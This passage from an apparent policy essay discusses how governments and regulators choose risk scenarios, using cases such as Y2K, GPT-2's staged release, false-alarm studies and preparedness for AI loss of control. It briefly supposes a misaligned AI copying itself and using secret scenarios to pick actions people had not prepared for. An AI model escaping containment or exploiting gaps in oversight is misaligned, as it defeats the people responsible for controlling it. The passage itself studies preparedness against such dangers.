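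The proposal separates the writers from the underwriters because the people who invent a frightening story may judge its likelihood poorly. This is a sensible response to Tetlock's finding that experts who worked through detailed scenarios raised their estimates too far, but it may not be enough, since the underwriters also have to read the story. The researchers accept that anxious underwriters could overrate a danger so much that banning or delaying AI seems justified when it is not. They calculate that this is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance a bad one.

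Underwriters also have much less information about AI risks than about car bombs. They know what buildings in Atlanta cost, but no one has claims data for a loss of control over AI. The agency could ask several separate groups for estimates and publish the full range instead of an average. It would also have to check that its stories describe different events, because adding up the losses from ten versions of the same cyberattack would count one danger ten times. Some stories would have to remain secret, because criminals could learn from them and a misaligned AI system might use them to choose actions that people had not prepared for.

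The estimates would be most useful if underwriters priced each disaster twice, with and without a particular capability. Carpenter and colleagues already want stories to include a step at which someone could prevent or reduce the harm. Suppose a power to shut down rented computers would reduce the loss in the earlier example from 500 to 100. At a 2% annual chance, the power would save 8 units a year on average. An official could compare that figure, which the pilot's ranking cannot provide, with the cost of creating and maintaining the power.

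### Are broad capabilities enough for the worst case?

A government that buys only capabilities that help in most scenarios may be well organised but unable to stop the most dangerous scenarios. Officials who know whom to call still need a way to isolate a model that is copying itself, much as British officials in 2020 needed testing capacity as well as general plans.

The pilot's results support this concern, though the same caution about their quality applies. Mengesha and colleagues compared the capabilities that would help in global catastrophes with those that only threats to human survival would require. The second group consisted entirely of containment measures, aimed at computing power, models, AI systems in use and infrastructure. The list is short enough for a government to work on directly, but a planner who ranked capabilities only by how many scenarios they help in could leave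 it until last.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 rated capabilities indispensable at the same time. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 28%. To raise that to 90%, each would need to work more than 99% of the time. The real odds are probably better, because emergencies usually offer more ways around a failure than a small team can foresee. Still, a government that spreads a fixed budget thinly over many capabilities could improve all of them and remain unable to contain a runaway system.

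Coordination is still a good place to start, because it is cheap and containment depends on it. Someone must have the authority to order a shutdown, and the cloud company must know that the order is genuine. Deciding how far to prepare the containment measures themselves is harder. Drafting a law and rehearsing it with cloud companies costs little compared with the damage from an AI disaster, but a mistaken shutdown could interrupt hospitals and banks, and a government could abuse the power against its opponents or a company it disliked. Rehearsals would help show which services depend on the same computers, and legislators could limit each order to a few days unless a court renews it.

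## False alarms and missed warnings compared

A body that prepares for an uncertain future can do too much, too little or the wrong thing. The table compares how eight groups of planners chose which futures to plan for, and shows which of these errors have been documented so far.

| Case | Who chose | Test of plausibility | Probabilities | Treatment of the extreme case | What would prompt revision | Documented error |
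|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1975) and mirror bacteria (2024) | Biologists in the field | A coherent causal path to harm | None | Defer the most dangerous experiments; never create mirror bacteria | New safety evidence | Probably too much caution about routine DNA work; too early to judge mirror bacteria |
| Swine flu (1976), Britain's influenza plan, Disease X | Health officials and their advisers | Resemblance to past outbreaks; in Britain, also a minimum likelihood | None in 1976; yes in Britain | Vaccinate everyone (1976); plan for a reasonable worst case (Britain) | No agreed trigger in 1976; periodic reassessment in Britain | Probably too much in October 1976; the wrong disease before 2020 |
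| High-emission climate scenarios | Climate modellers | "Non-negligible" likelihood, by judgment | For warming, not for emissions | Keep one high scenario | A new round every six to eight years | Users treated an extreme case as the expected one |
| Britain's AI scenarios for 2030 | Government Office for Science | Consistent, and experts felt it could happen | None | One scenario of five | No agreed sign | Lowest capability level out of date by 2026 |
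| International AI panels | Mostly academic experts | Evidence cannot rule it out (OECD) | None of their own | Include it in the range | New data and later reports | Slowest software trajectory already too slow |
| EU code and OpenAI's framework | Appointed drafters; the company | "Reasonably foreseeable"; an identifiable causal path | Left to companies | Set thresholds that require safeguards | New capabilities or serious incidents | Too little protection during testing |
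| Intelligence explosion | AI researchers | A coherent path consistent with the evidence (2026) | Rarely | Doubted in 2009; a planning case in 2026 | None named in 2009; company data in 2026 | None so far |
| Capability planning for AI crises | A small research team | A scenario that fits each combination of factors | None | Prefer the most severe scenario that fits | Signs that prompt a review | None so far; untested |

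Specialists made most of the choices in all eight cases. Many of their errors came from keeping a reasonable first choice after the evidence had changed, as with the swine flu programme, the rules for recombinant DNA, the high-emission scenarios and the lower end of Britain's AI range. Britain's influenza plan is different, because the SARS outbreak had exposed its weakness long before Covid-19.

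The groups differed most in their use of probabilities. British risk officials estimated a likelihood for each scenario but still prepared for the wrong disease, because they could only estimate likelihoods for scenarios they had listed. Most of the AI groups gave no probabilities. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* criticises the general shift from asking what is probable to asking what is possible, arguing that it encourages people to dramatise uncertainty. This criticism fits how some people used RCP8.5, but it applies less well to the OECD's trajectories, which include one where progress stalls.

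These eight cases are not a random sample, so counting the errors in the last column would not show how often planners overreact. Two larger collections of cases come closer to showing that.

### How common are false alarms?

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases that critics had called regulatory false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases qualified. The table counts the verdicts listed in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

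| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

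The other three false alarms were the swine flu programme, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease again destroyed much of the harvest. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The numbers do not support such a broad conclusion. The 88 cases came from critics' writings, mostly from four sources, so four out of 88 is the share of accusations that held up. To learn how often precaution proves unnecessary, researchers would need a sample drawn from all precautionary measures, including those that nobody criticised. A different definition would also change the count. If regulators had acted in all 32 uncertain cases and later research cleared every one, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41%.

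In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the researchers had called many risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm. Cox argued, for example, that they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as causal. Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgments are partly subjective, but remain confident that false alarms are rare.

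The study counts risks that turned out not to exist, which is different from counting overreactions. Even when it correctly classifies a risk as real, the regulation may not have been worth its cost, since a government can spend far too much on a small danger. Acting on a false alarm can also be reasonable. Hansen and Tickner defend the saccharin warning because the sweetener caused cancer in rats, and nobody could have known then that the mechanism was irrelevant to people. They also do not think the decision to vaccinate against swine flu was obviously an overreaction.

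Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators try harder to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing real dangers. If so, false alarms should be rare, because regulators act only when the evidence is strong. A government that acted on weaker evidence would probably raise more of them.

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) has the opposite selection problem, because it contains only missed warnings. The harm in these cases included hundreds of thousands of deaths from a cancer that asbestos causes. The editors invited industry representatives to submit false alarms, but found no suitable examples. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency named the year 2000 computer problem as a possible case for later study. The second volume (2013) covered false alarms in a chapter by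 Hansen and Tickner.

The agency asked that the first volume judge decisions by the standards of the time, which reduces hindsight bias. But anyone who starts from a disaster and looks for an early warning will probably find one, and will not see similar warnings that came to nothing. Suppose regulators hear 200 warnings and 20 are right. A book about those 20 would make warnings look extremely reliable, yet a government that acted on all 200 would have responded to 180 false alarms. Acting on all of them would still be worthwhile if each precaution cost less than a tenth of what it saved when the warning was right.

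### The year 2000 problem

Many early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. By the 1990s, people feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and that power, transport and banking systems would fail. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate. When the date arrived, hundreds of faults were reported, including delayed health insurance payments and problems with a spy satellite system, but there was no serious disruption.

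The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the American effort to prepare for Y2K, which cost about $100 billion, had been necessary. Quiggin (2004) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money had been wasted, and that organisations should have repaired only their most critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only when they failed.

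A quiet New Year in a well-prepared country reveals very little about whether the repairs were needed, because both sides expected one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault would cause serious failures without repairs, and a 95% chance that a thorough programme would prevent them. After a quiet New Year, that person should lower the first estimate only to about 49%.

A country that did little provides a better test. If light preparation would have prevented serious failures only 30% of the time, a quiet New Year there should lower the estimate from 50% to about 23%. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Before the New Year, the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that the Senate committee was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers.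 None of them suffered serious failures.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted it was somewhat surprised and offered several explanations. Outsiders had known little about how much other countries depended on computers. Countries that started late worked faster by using tools and lessons from those that had started early, and multinational companies repaired their own operations abroad. Some organisations also switched to manual systems, put extra staff on duty or set their clocks back.

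Quiggin replied that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that countries with older software should have had more trouble. He also asked why Australia had not borrowed what it needed, if latecomers could do so. That is a reasonable question about one country, but if every country had waited, there would have been no tools to borrow. Comparing heavy and light spenders can therefore show what the extra spending achieved given everyone else's work, but not what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

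The comparison also depends on honest reporting. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. Comparing firms within one country avoids some of these difficulties. Many small American businesses made few preparations, yet few reported failures. Over 70% of companies surveyed had experienced faults before the date, and the public had noticed almost none of them, so the fault was real but companies could usually fix it quickly.

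People could have learned some of this in time to save money. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999 and the rest later. Quiggin observed that no critical system had failed in 1999 and concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That was reasonable, but a year with zero failures can easily happen by luck. If failures were independent, the 1999 record would have been compatible with an expected five or six critical failures in 2000.

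The evidence on chips built into machinery arrived later. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%. Thorough work on critical systems was therefore probably justified, but checking nearly everything, down to microwave ovens, was an overreaction. Looking back in *Y2K*, Quiggin agrees that repairing systems such as satellite navigation was important.

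Quiggin attributes the excess largely to incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure, but one who spent too much could claim the spending had worked. This may help explain why companies and governments that routinely opposed precaution on global warming championed it here, a puzzle Phillimore and Davison (2002) noted in *A precautionary tale*. Quiggin suggests appointing official sceptics and evaluating such programmes afterwards. Slate noted that no government, private or academic body had looked into the matter after the Senate committee's report.

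### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and other deceptive text, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

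That quiet period could mean that the caution worked or that the model was not very dangerous. The months after the full release are better evidence because the restriction had ended. No major campaign of misuse is known to have followed. Two graduate students had built a similar model by August, so withholding the original offered limited protection. But the delay was short and reversible, and it gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions. It was probably a reasonable precaution against a danger that turned out to be small, though the episode is weak evidence about far more capable models.

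### Sunstein's objection

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a possible serious harm even without proof that it will occur. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in the early 2000s that this rule can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Banning a pesticide may protect wildlife but allow malaria to spread, and delaying a drug may prevent side effects but leave patients untreated. Sunstein thought the rule's advice seems clear only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

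The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* identifies a similar assumption behind cautious regulation, that governments can remove a hazard without creating significant new ones. This assumption is often wrong. Nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning them. A strong precautionary rule would have forbidden both banning nitrites and allowing them, because either choice carried a risk.

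Defenders of precaution reply that regulators usually have more than two options. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical that helps stop nitrite from forming cancer-causing substances. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of these substances. Hansen and Tickner therefore want regulators to compare several options before choosing one. They add that precautions can encourage innovation, as when doubts about saccharin helped other sweeteners enter the market.

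Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, defends precaution by distinguishing pure science from research that bears on people's welfare. It makes sense in pure science to avoid claiming an effect that does not exist, but overlooking a real harm can be the worse mistake when welfare is at stake. This distinction is a sound reason not to demand laboratory standards of proof before protecting people, but it does not fully answer Sunstein, because precautions can also harm people.

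The nitrite case is a better answer, but it depended on someone finding a third option. Without one, a government has to compare the likelihood and severity of the dangers on both sides. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments consider the precautions' costs and any new risks they would create.

His objection therefore applies more strongly to a long halt to advanced AI than to a ban on creating mirror bacteria. Chemists could probably provide most of the benefits of mirror bacteria in another way, so banning them carries little risk of its own. A long halt to advanced AI could delay medical advances and defences against cyberattacks, or give the lead to a less careful developer. Appealing to caution is not enough to determine whether those losses outweigh the danger.

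### Do extreme AI risks crowd out present harms?

Preparing for extreme risks may draw attention away from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords took a milder view. It called fears for human survival exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

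Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

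The extreme headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophes.

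In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extreme headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment found a non-significant increase of 0.11 points. On balance, the experiments are good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individuals immediately after they read a few headlines, but they cannot show the effect of years of news coverage.

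The experiments also provide little evidence about institutions. A person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but an agency with a fixed budget cannot assign the same money or the same specialist to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

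Some official lists have narrowed in the way critics fear, including the EU code's list of compulsory risks and the list in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. But both lists narrowed for other reasons, and neither change shows that work on extreme risks took money from other work.

Better evidence would come from budgets and staff records. Researchers could track these records before and after agencies set up teams for extreme AI risks, and compare them with records from similar agencies that did not. If spending to address discrimination or fraud fell only where the new teams appeared, that would support the critics. If the teams brought new money, or built tools such as incident reporting that both kinds of work can use, the critics' case would be much weaker.
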